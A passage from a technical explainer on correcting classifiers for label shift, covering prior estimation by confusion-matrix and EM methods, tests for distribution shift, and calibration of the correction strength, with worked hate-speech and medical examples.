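and solving for ρ gives exactly 0.1. With more labels there is one such equation for each predicted label, and the rates form a table called the confusion matrix, which researchers estimate on labelled data held back from training. Saerens and colleagues described this as the standard procedure in 2002. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, trace it back to an epidemiology paper of 1966.

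Lipton and colleagues open with the example of a pneumonia detector. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%, and they suspect the real rate is even higher, since a model trained when pneumonia was rare will miss many cases. If the detector catches half of all cases and flagged 0.1% of patients in normal times, their method gives a January rate of about 10%.

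The estimate provably approaches the true frequencies as the data grow, provided that the class-conditional distributions are the same in both data sets, every label that occurs at deployment also occurs in training, and the confusion matrix is invertible. The last condition rules out a classifier that responds to two labels identically. The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated, because the method uses only how often it errs and does not take its probabilities at face value.

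A poor classifier still makes the estimate noisy. In the toy model, solving the equation means dividing by 0.6, the difference between the two rates, so an error of 1 percentage point in the observed 26% becomes an error of 1.7 points in the estimate. If the feature occurred in 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, the same error would become one of 10 points.

The noise can produce impossible answers. Vucetic and Obradovic, in *Classification on Data with Biased Class Distribution*, give an example with the toy model's 80% and 20% rates. If 90% of a small sample receives the positive label, the equation gives 117% positives and −17% negatives. They use the bootstrap to deal with this, drawing many random resamples of the data and repeating the calculation on each. They then discard the impossible results and average the rest. In 16 simulated settings, the resulting 90% confidence intervals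 contained the true frequencies between 83% and 92% of the time. They were interested in disordered proteins, which do not settle into a single three-dimensional structure. Nobody knew how common these were in nature, and the databases were little help because crystallographers were reluctant to publish results on them.

#### The EM algorithm

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general technique for estimating quantities when part of the data is hidden. Here the labels are hidden. The procedure starts from the training prior and repeats two steps:

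1. Correct every posterior with the target-prior formula, using the current estimate of ρ.
2. Average the corrected posteriors over all the new inputs, and take the result as the new estimate of ρ.

On the toy model at a true prevalence of 10%, it goes like this.

| Round | Current estimate | Posterior with the feature | Posterior without it | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.356 |
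| 2 | 0.356 | 0.689 | 0.121 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.595 | 0.084 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.217 | 0.526 | 0.065 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 0.124 | 0.361 | 0.034 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.103 | 0.315 | 0.028 | 0.103 |

The first average is too high because the posteriors still partly reflect the 50% prior. But it is below 50%, so using it as the next prior lowers the posteriors and their average. The estimate settles at 10%, where the prior equals the average of the posteriors it produces. Each round makes the observed inputs more probable under the estimated prior, so the end point is the maximum-likelihood estimate. With fixed class-conditional distributions, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the priors, so any local maximum is also a global one, although Saerens and colleagues warn that the algorithm might stop at a merely local maximum. If a label's estimated prior is exactly zero, it stays at zero in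 every later round, which is a reason to start with every label above zero.

EM converges slowly here because one weak feature provides little information about each case. It needed at most five rounds with the networks that Saerens and colleagues trained, which had 20 features. Each estimate is an average of probabilities, so EM cannot return an impossible value such as 117%. But it assumes the model's probabilities are accurate, so it depends on calibration in a way the confusion-matrix method does not.

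At a prevalence of 10%, a case with the feature has a 31% chance of being positive, and one without it has a 3% chance. Both are below 50%, so the corrected model never predicts "positive". Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, which is the best result if the goal is to make the fewest mistakes, but it misses every positive case.

### The experiments of Saerens and colleagues

Saerens and colleagues tried both methods on the artificial two-class Ringnorm data and on three medical data sets covering diabetes, breast cancer and liver disorders. They always trained on equal numbers of each class, with only 50 cases per class for the medical data. In each medical test set, they removed cases from the smaller class so that it made up 20% of the set.

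| Test data | True share of first class | EM estimate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm | 10% | 14.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Ringnorm | 50% | 49.2% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| Ringnorm | 90% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
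| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM recovered most of the accuracy that the true prior would have given. Its estimates were biased towards 50%, the training value, but estimating 14.7% instead of 10% on the Ringnorm test lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The confusion-matrix method gave worse estimates on most of the data, including 18.1% for the Ringnorm test and 31.3% for diabetes. Its accuracy was still close to EM's, except on diabetes, where it reached 74.4%.

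The medical gains look less impressive when compared with a baseline that always predicts the larger class. That class made up 80% of each medical test set, so the baseline would have scored 80%. On diabetes and liver disorders, even the correction with the true prior scored lower than this. The correction pushed weak models towards the more common class, which raises accuracy whether or not the models can distinguish the classes well. The corrected network did beat the baseline on Ringnorm at 10%, where the baseline scores 90%.

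The researchers also deliberately weakened the networks by cutting the training set from 1,000 cases to 100. EM's estimate rose from about 22% to about 25%, against a true share of 20%. The number of unlabelled test cases made little difference, even when it fell to 100. In related work on labelling maps from remote-sensing data, a task with many classes, Saerens and colleagues reported that the same procedure raised the classification rate of a logistic regression by 5.8%.

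#### Testing whether the prior has changed

When the test set had the same 50% split as the training set, EM had nothing to correct and lowered accuracy on Ringnorm by 0.1 points. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend running a likelihood-ratio test first and correcting only if it finds a significant change in the label distribution.

The test compares how probable the new inputs are under the estimated prior and under the training prior. For one input, the ratio of the two probabilities is Σ [ρ(y)/π(y)] · p(y|x), the same sum used to rescale the corrected posteriors. The test statistic is twice the sum of the logarithms of these ratios over all inputs. If the prior has not changed and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom. In the toy model, 100 cases, 26 of which have the feature, give a value of 24.0. If the prevalence were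 still 50%, the value would exceed 6.6 only 1% of the time, so 100 unlabelled cases are more than enough to show that the prevalence has changed. On Ringnorm, the test was significant in all ten runs at every changed prior and in none of the ten runs at 50%.

Lipton and colleagues offer a test that needs no probabilities. Under their three conditions, the label frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the predicted labels have changed, so comparing the predictions on old and new data is enough. With either test, a difference can't be reliably attributed to the label frequencies if the posts themselves have changed.

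### How well the estimators hold up

The EM procedure of Saerens and colleagues became standard, but Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, found that it can do serious harm. They randomly sampled news stories at random label frequencies, trained several kinds of classifier, and ran EM on the outputs, in more than 140,000 runs. With two labels, EM reduced the error in the estimated frequencies by 44% on average when the classifiers were calibrated, but increased it by 73% when they were not.

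EM performed worse as the number of labels grew. For calibrated classifiers, it increased the average error in the label frequencies by 13% with five labels and by 251% with 37. One version of the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the posteriors, improved by 28% with two labels and by 6% with five, but worsened by 28% with ten and by 72% with 37. With many labels, EM often failed to converge.

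The number of labels may not fully explain EM's poor results. Each run used 1,000 training documents regardless of the number of labels, so 37 labels had about 27 documents each on average, which left little data for training and calibrating the classifiers. EM did much better with ten labels in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), which trained an image classifier on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and used up to 4,000 more for calibration.

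Their results show how much the choice between the two methods depends on calibration. They drew test sets in which a few labels dominated and some were missing, and measured the squared error of the estimated ratios ρ(y)/π(y). The table gives that error, in thousandths, with 2,500 calibration images.

| Estimator | Uncalibrated outputs | After bias-corrected temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted labels | 50.1 | – |
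| Confusion matrix, regularised | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| EM | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| New method (LEIP) | 12.6 | 2.1 |

Bias-corrected temperature scaling calibrates a classifier by rescaling the logits and shifting each label's logit by a constant. The confusion-matrix method barely needed it, but EM went from clearly worse than that method to better. This agrees with two earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues build on. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar found in 2020 that EM with this kind of calibration consistently beat the confusion-matrix methods. In the same year, Garg and colleagues showed that both approaches match the distribution of a model's outputs between the two data sets. In their account, the confusion matrix itself does the calibrating, while EM needs a separate calibrator. They also showed that EM needs the full set of probabilities to be correct, not just the top one.

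Zhang and colleagues propose LEIP, a method that does not iterate. It first counts the labels of the most confident predictions, which are nearly always right. Then it works through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, corrects each prediction with the frequencies counted so far, and adds the resulting label to the count. It had the lowest error in most of the calibrated tests, though only on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

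When Zhang and colleagues put the better frequency estimates into the formula under extreme shift, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall over the labels fell by a significant margin. (Recall is the share of a label's examples that the classifier finds, so its average is 1 minus the balanced error.) Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers to new priors are not consistently effective. The fall in recall is to be expected, however, because adjusting to the deployment prior minimises the total number of mistakes, which lowers recall on labels that have become very rare, as it did for positives in the toy model. The uniform prior is the better choice when the goal is high average recall.

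Lipton and colleagues instead used their estimates to retrain the classifier, weighting each example by ρ(y)/π(y). For deep networks, this now looks like the weaker option. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton in which the effect of such weights faded as training went on, a problem that correcting the outputs avoids.

### Acting on an uncertain prior

Many decisions do not need an exact prior. *Decouple then Converge* (2024) shows that logit adjustment with a misjudged prior leaves the decision unchanged if the gap between the two highest adjusted logits is more than twice the correction strength times the largest error in any log prior. The same argument covers errors in a deployment prior. For the example post on the new platform, the gap between "benign" and "hateful" is 2.155, so the decision holds if each of the three frequencies is within a factor of 2.9 of the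 truth. This is a worst-case bound, and some larger errors also leave the decision unchanged. If the share of offensive posts stays at 2%, the label changes only when hateful posts reach 8% of the platform, eight times the assumed share.

When the choice is less clear, one option is the min-max criterion, an older rule that Saerens and colleagues mention. It uses the least favourable prior, so it needs no estimate of the actual one. In the toy model, this means predicting "positive" whenever the feature is present, which is right 80% of the time at any prevalence. The model tuned to a prevalence of 10% is right 90% of the time if the prevalence is 10%, but 10% of the time if it is 90%.

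Wei and colleagues look for a compromise with DROPS, a method that tries to maximise the lowest accuracy across all priors within a chosen distance δ of a chosen target prior. At δ = 0 this is the ordinary accuracy under the target prior, and for very large δ it is the accuracy on the worst single label. DROPS keeps the trained model and changes only the weights g(y) in the formula. It raises the weights of labels with high losses on a labelled validation set, rescales the predictions, and repeats. Wei and colleagues tested it with a uniform target prior on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common label had 100 times as many training images as the rarest.

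| | Average over labels | Worst prior within δ = 1 | Worst single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.3% | 43.3% | 36.0% |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 77.9% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| DROPS | 80.2% | 75.5% | 71.6% |

Plain logit adjustment already raised accuracy on the worst label considerably. DROPS raised it further and also had a higher average accuracy across labels. If the model's probabilities were exact, no weights could beat the uniform prior on that average, so the learned weights were probably also correcting errors in the probabilities. On CIFAR-100, with 100 labels and the same imbalance, DROPS had a slightly lower average than plain logit adjustment (43.2% versus 43.7%) but higher accuracy on the worst label (8.6% versus 3.4%). DROPS also needs a balanced set of labelled validation images, whereas plain logit adjustment can use just the training label counts.

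Label frequencies can also keep changing after deployment, and work from 2026 tries to track them as the data arrive. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) runs a version of EM on a stream of images. It assumes a uniform training prior for a model that never had a fixed list of labels. Alsulaimawi handles the two-label case with a running estimate of the rare label's frequency, which combines each new input's posterior with the share of recent inputs whose likelihood ratio favours the rare label. In a simulation where the rare label's true share jumped from 3% to 12%, the estimate caught up after about 30 to 50 inputs.

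Alsulaimawi measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the rare label. On a biology data set whose rare label was four times rarer than in training, the method scored 0.48, against 0.42 for the confusion-matrix method and 0.40 for logit adjustment. He also argues that the estimate converges to the true prior, up to the error in the likelihood ratios. The toy model casts doubt on this. At a prevalence of 10%, even an exact likelihood ratio favours "positive" in 26% of cases, and the method does not correct this share for false positives. The estimate will therefore tend to be too high when positives are rare. That may have helped the F1 score, because a prior that is too high makes a classifier more likely to predict the rare label.

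## When the correction is exact

The target-prior formula, which multiplies each probability by ρ(y)/π(y) and rescales, gives exactly the deployment posterior if ρ is the true deployment prior and four premises hold:

1. The model's outputs are the true posterior for the training data.
2. The class-conditional distributions are the same at deployment as in training.
3. The prior that the correction subtracts is the one the outputs contain.
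4. Every label had a non-zero probability in training.

Saerens and colleagues consider it natural to require that the class-conditional distributions stay the same, because they do whenever researchers choose training examples by label alone. Plain post-hoc logit adjustment needs the same premises, with a uniform ρ.

### Outputs that are not the training posterior

Suppose 2% of training posts are hateful and a post has a true 10% chance of being hateful. An overconfident network doubles the log-odds, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81 and the output is 1.2%. This error is harmless at the usual 50% threshold, because "not hateful" is the better label at both 10% and 1.2%. Subtracting the log prior multiplies the odds by 49. This would raise the true probability to a balanced posterior of 84%, but it raises the network's output to only 38%, so the classifier wrongly labels the post "not hateful".

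*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains why this happens. An error in the log-odds stays the same size when the prior changes, but the resulting error in the probability may grow or shrink. Here the log-odds are off by 2.2 before and after the correction, but the probability error grows from 9 to 47 percentage points. Recalibrating the outputs first or changing the correction strength can reduce such errors.

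### Subtracting a prior that the outputs do not contain

Suppose a team collects posts that are 90% benign, 8% offensive and 2% hateful, then trains on equal numbers of each. For the post from the worked example, a perfect network would output 6%, 28% and 66%, which is already the balanced posterior. If a colleague who knows only the original frequencies divides these outputs by them, they would get 0.2%, 9% and 90% after normalizing. Those probabilities would be right for a platform where 79% of all posts are hateful.

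A prompted language model has no training set for the task, so its users can't compute the prior from label counts and have to measure it from the model's outputs.

### Probabilities of zero

The formula fails for a label with no training examples, because its prior is zero. Replacing that zero with a small number doesn't help much, since the corrected probability then depends on the number chosen.

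Reweighting cannot correct an output probability of zero, since zero times any factor is still zero. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options supplied by the user, and found that it gave the correct option a probability of zero on some examples. Rounding can also produce zeros. Suppose 0.1% of training posts are hateful and a model gives a post a 0.4% chance of being hateful. Corrected to equal class priors, that probability is 80%, but if the model's interface rounds to whole percentages, it returns 0% and the corrected value is also 0%.

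The premise about zeros has a stricter form that covers inputs as well as labels. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) assumes that anything with zero probability in training, including any combination of input and label, also has zero probability at deployment, which he calls a rather strong assumption. A training set with thousands of hateful posts can still violate it if people later write hateful posts using a code word that appeared only in benign posts before. The training posterior of "hateful" for posts with that word is zero, so the corrected posterior is zero too. If the word never appeared before, there is no training posterior to correct, and the network's output is an extrapolation.

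### When the posts of one label change

A model is trained on equal numbers of hateful and benign posts. A cue, such as a slur, appears in 80% of the hateful posts and 10% of the benign ones, so the model gives a post with the cue an 89% chance of being hateful. On the platform, only 10% of posts are hateful. Out of 1,000 posts there, 80 hateful and 90 benign ones contain the cue, so the true probability is 80/170, or 47%, which matches the value from the formula.

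Now suppose people learn to avoid the slur, so it appears in only 40% of hateful posts. Out of 1,000 posts, 40 hateful and 90 benign ones contain it, so the true probability that a post with the slur is hateful is 0.31. The corrected output is still 0.47, because neither the model nor the label frequencies have changed. For posts without the slur, the corrected output is 0.024, but the true probability is 0.069, since 60 of these 870 posts are hateful. The correction therefore overestimates the probability for posts with the slur and underestimates it for posts without it. Changing the prior cannot fix both errors, because it moves every post's odds in the same direction.

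Evasion also biases estimates of the deployment prior. The cue now appears in 13% of posts. EM and the confusion-matrix method both rely on the old rates, in which the cue appears in 80% of hateful posts and 10% of benign ones, so both would estimate a prevalence of 4.3%. A platform that tracked hate speech this way would report a fall of more than half when the amount of hate speech had not changed.

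### When only the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, the input frequencies change but the posterior p(y|x) stays the same. In the toy model from the previous section, cases with a feature have an 80% chance of being positive and cases without it have a 20% chance. Half of the training cases had the feature. Suppose the feature is a symptom, the training cases were patients referred to a hospital, and the hospital now screens the general public, of whom 10% have the symptom. If the same chances hold for the general public, the prevalence falls from 50% to 26%.

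The model's outputs are still exactly right and need no correction. A team that applies the formula because prevalence is lower will wrongly reduce an output of 0.8 to 0.58 and one of 0.2 to 0.08. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) warns that label-shift methods may drastically worsen calibration when the real cause is covariate shift.

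Estimating the prior with EM would be even worse here. Under label shift, at least 20% of patients should have the symptom, even if nobody is ill. Only 10% do, so the best-fitting prevalence is zero, and EM would move every patient's probability of illness towards zero, although 26% of them are ill. The confusion-matrix method would return −17%, which is useless as an estimate, but the team could at least tell from it that something is wrong.

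### Exact probabilities, exact decisions and exact averages

The correction can give wrong probabilities and still lead to the right decisions. The table compares the examples above, using the true deployment prior in each correction.

| What changes at deployment | Corrected probability with the cue or symptom | True probability | Average corrected probability | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
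| Label frequencies only | 47% | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| Label frequencies, plus evasion | 47% | 31% | 8% | 10% |
| Mix of inputs only | 58% | 80% | 13% | 26% |

With a 50% threshold, the corrected classifier makes the best possible decision in every case in the table, with or without the cue, so errors in its probabilities wouldn't affect a platform that only needs a label for each post. But if the platform sent posts to a moderator whenever the probability exceeded 40%, it would wrongly send those with the cue in the evasion example. A hospital that planned its beds from the average probability would expect half as many patients as it gets.

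The average can also be right when the individual probabilities are wrong. A model that gives every post a 10% chance of being hateful has the correct average on this platform but does not distinguish between posts. Iqbal and colleagues make this point about their own method, which treats a model's average prediction as its prior. The true posterior averages to the label frequencies, but other outputs can too. A matching average is even weaker evidence with EM, because once EM has converged, the average of its corrected outputs always equals its estimated prior. In the evasion example, both are 4.3%.

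The average of exact balanced posteriors over real data usually differs from the true label shares. *Decouple then Converge* shows that the two can differ when the labels overlap. On the platform where 10% of posts are hateful and nobody evades detection, the balanced posterior is 89% for posts with the cue and 18% for the rest, which averages to 30% over all posts. Counting hate speech therefore requires the deployment prior, even if the platform uses a uniform one to label posts.

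### The general condition

Label shift is sufficient for the correction to be exact, but the correction also works under a wider condition. Write p(x, y) for the share of the training data with input x and label y, and q(x, y) for the same share at deployment. Suppose that

q(x, y) = w(y) · h(x) · p(x, y),

where w depends only on the label and h only on the input. Dividing by the sum over all labels gives the deployment posterior:

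q(y|x) = w(y) h(x) p(x, y) / Σ w(y′) h(x) p(x, y′) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ w(y′) p(y′|x).

The factors h(x) and p(x) are the same in every term of the sum, so they cancel. Multiplying the training posterior by w(y) and rescaling is therefore exact, however much the mix of inputs has changed.

The converse also holds. Suppose some set of weights w(y) gives the right posterior for every input, so that q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum used for rescaling. Multiplying both sides by q(x), the frequency of the input at deployment, gives

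q(x, y) = w(y) · [q(x) / (p(x) Z(x))] · p(x, y).

The bracket depends only on x, so it can serve as h(x). A correction that uses one fixed factor per label can be exact only when this condition holds.

Tasche calls the condition factorizable joint shift, a name from earlier work by He and colleagues. It reduces to label shift when h is constant and to covariate shift when w is constant. Any such change is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. In an earlier paper, *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), Tasche expressed the condition in terms of the class-conditional distributions p(x|y), whose ratio for any two labels may change only by a factor that is the same for all inputs. Evasion violates this condition because it halves the ratio of p(x|hateful) to p(x|benign) for posts with the cue, from 8 to 4, and triples it for posts without the cue,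 from 0.22 to 0.67.

#### The weights are not always ratios of label frequencies

Summing the condition over all inputs shows how the label frequencies change:

q(y)/π(y) = w(y) · (the average of h(x) over training examples with label y).

Under label shift, h is 1 everywhere and w(y) is the ratio of deployment to training frequency. Otherwise the average can differ between labels, so that ratio is the wrong weight.

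Suppose that users of the platform in the cue example report 50% of the posts with the cue and 10% of those without it, whether or not the posts are hateful. Of 1,000 posts on the platform, 80 hateful and 90 benign ones contain the cue, and 20 hateful and 810 benign ones do not. The queue of reported posts holds 40 hateful and 45 benign posts with the cue, and 2 hateful and 81 benign posts without it. A quarter of the queue is hateful, but a post with the cue still has a 47% chance (40 out of 85) of being hateful, the same as on the platform as a whole.

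The weights in the formula should come from the platform's prevalence of 10%, because users chose which posts to report by their wording. A team that labeled the entire queue by hand would correctly measure a prevalence of 25% there, but putting that figure into the formula would wrongly give 73% for a post with the cue.

Keyword-based datasets raise the same problem. Hateful tweets were about seven times as common in the lexicon-based data of Davidson and colleagues as in the random sample of Tonneau and colleagues. If a filter selects posts only by their text, and annotators would give the same text the same label in either dataset, this difference is pure covariate shift. A classifier trained on the lexicon tweets then already has the correct posterior for a tweet with a lexicon term, and correcting for the difference would wrongly cut the odds of "hateful" by a factor of roughly seven.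 (Tweets without any lexicon term had zero probability in the training data, so reweighting cannot help with them.) To get balanced posteriors for the platform's posts, the team should subtract the log of the platform's label frequencies, not the dataset's.

### How wrong the prior can be before the decision changes

The bound applied above to a misjudged deployment prior comes from *Decouple then Converge*. If each log prior is off by at most ε, each adjusted logit is off by at most τε, where τ is the strength of the correction. In the worst case, the winning label's logit falls by τε and the runner-up's rises by τε, so the decision stays the same if the gap between them is more than 2τε. The paper measures this gap under the true prior, but the argument is symmetric, so a team can also use the gap under the prior it has.

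In the worked example, where the correction strength is 1, "hateful" leads "offensive" by 0.875, so the label won't change if each log prior is off by at most 0.437, which means each assumed frequency is within a factor of 1.55 of the true one. The true frequency of hateful posts, assumed to be 2%, can then be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%, and that of offensive posts, assumed to be 8%, anywhere from 5.2% to 12.4%.

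At the corner of that range, with 3.1% hateful and 5.2% offensive, the two labels tie, so the bound cannot be tightened without more information about the errors. Most errors are less damaging. If only the hateful share is wrong, it has to reach about 4.8% before the label changes. If the hateful and offensive shares are both wrong by the same factor, the errors cancel when the two labels are compared.

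The bound guarantees only the predicted label. If 3% of the training posts were hateful, 8% offensive and 89% benign, the predicted label would still be "hateful", but its balanced posterior would be 57% instead of 66%.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) gives the same bound for any change to the logits, so the bound also covers errors in the network's own outputs. The overall error rate can therefore change by at most the share of inputs whose gap is too small to guarantee the same decision. If 6% of posts have such a gap, a wrong prior can raise or lower the error rate by at most 6 percentage points. The bound does not give the direction of the change, because some changed decisions correct a mistake and others introduce one.

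### Checking the premises

Three of the four premises mostly concern the training data, so a team can check them before deployment. Counting the labels shows whether any is missing, but not whether a new kind of post will appear later. The training code shows whether anyone resampled or reweighted the data. Held-out labelled examples show whether the outputs are calibrated. Calibration is a weaker condition than matching the true posterior, since it only requires the model to be right on average over posts that get the same score.

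The premise that class-conditional distributions stay the same is harder to check because it concerns posts that nobody has labelled yet. Much of the experimental evidence for the correction doesn't test this premise. Saerens and colleagues chose how many cases of each class to include in their test sets, and Iqbal and colleagues resampled labelled test sets, so the premise held by construction. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that more than the class frequencies may change in real deployments.

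#### What unlabelled data leave open

Suppose the toy model's symptom appears in 26% of new cases. Under label shift, the prevalence is 10% and a case with the symptom has a 31% chance of being positive. Under covariate shift, the prevalence is 35.6% and that chance is still 80%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so more unlabelled cases would not help to choose between them.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which should include the correct label at a chosen rate for every class. They construct two deployment populations that have the same inputs but different hidden labels, and therefore require different thresholds. A method without deployment labels has to treat the two alike, so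 to be reliable on both it must return needlessly large sets on one. The result applies when the shift between training and deployment is unrestricted, so it doesn't rule out methods that rely on label shift or another stated assumption.

Even when label shift is certain, unlabelled data may not be enough to determine the new label proportions. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) requires the class-conditional distributions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If a model can see only one cue, and that cue appears in 80% of hateful posts, 45% of offensive posts and 10% of benign posts, the model cannot distinguish a platform with only offensive posts from one that is half hateful and half benign, because the cue appears in 45% of posts on both.

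#### Tests that can reject label shift

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the label shift assumption is false. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification under prior probability shift*, test the assumption for two labels. Under label shift, the distribution of the model's scores on new data must be a mixture of the distributions of its scores for positives and for negatives in training. Their test finds the closest such mixture, then uses simulations to check whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. The tests that Saerens and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues proposed can't check the assumption, because they take label shift as given and test whether the label frequencies have changed.

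In the screening example, this test would reject label shift given enough patients, because 10% lies outside the range of 20% to 80% that mixtures can produce. It would miss the violation in the evasion example, where the cue's share of 13% lies between 10% and 80%. The test can detect more violations when scores vary continuously, because the whole shape of the distribution has to fit a mixture.

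Even then, the test can miss some changes, as a simulation by Vaz and colleagues shows. In training, the scores of negatives followed a bell curve centred on 0 and those of positives followed one centred on 2. At deployment, 60% of cases were positive, and the researchers varied the centre of the negatives' curve. The test had high power for most positions of the curve. But if the negatives' curve is also centred on 2, the new scores exactly fit a population of 100% positives, so the test cannot detect the change.

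Roschewitz and colleagues tried to identify the type of change in medical images. Their procedure first tests whether the new images differ from a reference set, using both the classifier's outputs and features from a separate network trained without labels. If they differ, it estimates the new disease prevalence, resamples the reference set to match, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the procedure attributes it to prevalence. If the difference remains, the procedure attributes it to a change in the images themselves and checks the classifier's outputs again to determine whether prevalence also changed.

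On chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, Roschewitz and colleagues correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 test images and 95% of the time with 1,000. With 1,000 images, they also identified 85% of the cases in which both had changed. The separate features were essential, because tests on the classifier's outputs alone detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. These are good results, but the researchers created every shift themselves from a short list of types, such as a different mix of scanners. Tests on unlabelled data still cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same inputs.

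#### Tests with a few deployment labels

With some labelled deployment data, a team can test directly whether p(x|y) has changed. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) provides separate tests for changes in the label frequencies, the inputs, p(x|y) and p(y|x). The test for p(x|y) pools the old and new examples and shuffles the tags "old" and "new" among examples with the same label. If p(x|y) is unchanged, the two groups should differ about as much after shuffling as before.

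The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures each change. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence of the joint distribution is the sum of a part for the label frequencies and a part for p(x|y). In the evasion example, these are 0.368 and 0.038, so the label frequencies account for about nine-tenths of the total. A team that looked only at the total would probably attribute the change to the prior and overlook the evasion.

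Looking at each label separately makes the evasion easy to find. A random sample of 200 posts from the platform would contain about 20 hateful ones, and about 8 of those would have the cue. If 80% of hateful posts still had the cue, the chance of finding it in 8 or fewer would be about 1 in 10,000. The sample has to come from the whole platform, because a queue of reported posts contains too many posts with the cue.

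Such checks require labelling many examples when a label is rare. At a prevalence of 0.2%, finding 20 hateful posts means labelling about 10,000 posts. Han and colleagues show that the number of labelled examples needed per label in their problem grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error takes four times as many examples.

When labels arrive slowly, *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) offers a way to test an already proposed correction, for example one based on domain knowledge, against each labelled outcome as it comes in. A positive result confirms that the correction is consistent with the incoming data, but does not measure how large the shift is.

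## Miscalibrated outputs and the strength of the correction

A neural network's outputs often differ from the true posterior for the training data, which violates the first of the four premises. Changing the correction strength τ removes some of these errors. Others need a separate correction for each label, and some can't be fixed by any change to the logits.

### When every logit is off by the same factor

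A model is overconfident if its probabilities are too extreme and underconfident if they are too close to even. In the simplest case, its logits are the true ones multiplied by a single factor c, which is above 1 for an overconfident model and below 1 for an underconfident one. The network in the previous section that doubled the log-odds has c = 2.

In that example, 2% of training posts were hateful, and a post with a true 10% chance of being hateful had a balanced posterior of 84%. The table adds other values of c. Its last column gives the true chance above which the corrected classifier predicts "hateful". This threshold should be 2%.

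| Factor c | Model's output | Output after correction at strength 1 | True chance needed for "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 94% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 10% | 84% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 38% | 12.5% |

At strength 1, the overconfident model misses every hateful post whose true chance of being hateful is between 2% and 12.5%, and the underconfident model flags posts that are almost certainly harmless.

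The right strength follows in one step. Write s(y) for the true logit of label y and z(y) = c · s(y) for the model's. The label that minimises the balanced error has the largest s(y) − log π(y). Multiplying this by a positive number does not change which label comes first, and

c · [s(y) − log π(y)] = z(y) − c · log π(y).

The right strength is therefore τ = c. A deployment prior needs the same factor, so its term becomes c · log ρ(y).

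Dividing the model's logits by c and then subtracting the log prior at strength 1 gives the same labels as subtracting it at strength c from the original logits. Menon and colleagues interpret every strength other than 1 this way, as a correction of rescaled logits. The probabilities differ, however. Subtracting at strength 2 from the overconfident model's logits gives the post a 97% chance of being hateful, because the adjusted logits are still twice as large as they should be. Dividing first gives the correct 84%, so a team that needs probabilities as well as labels should divide before subtracting.

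### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a standard calibration method that divides all logits by one number, the temperature T. A team chooses the T that minimises the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples held back from training. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that overconfident networks in practice yield a T above 1, which makes the probabilities more even.

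Temperature scaling alone never changes the predicted label. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) reports that it improved calibration on images of digits and left every predicted label unchanged. The temperature can affect the label if the log prior is subtracted afterwards, because scaling shrinks the gaps between the logits but not the log prior.

Menon and colleagues suggest choosing τ by how well calibrated the outputs are on held-out data. Alternatively, they suggest keeping τ at 1 and training the network to be calibrated, for example with label smoothing, which replaces training targets of 100% with slightly lower ones. Many teams prefer to try several values of τ and keep the one with the lowest balanced error on validation data. If all logits are off by the same factor, choosing τ by calibration and choosing it by balanced error give the same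 value.

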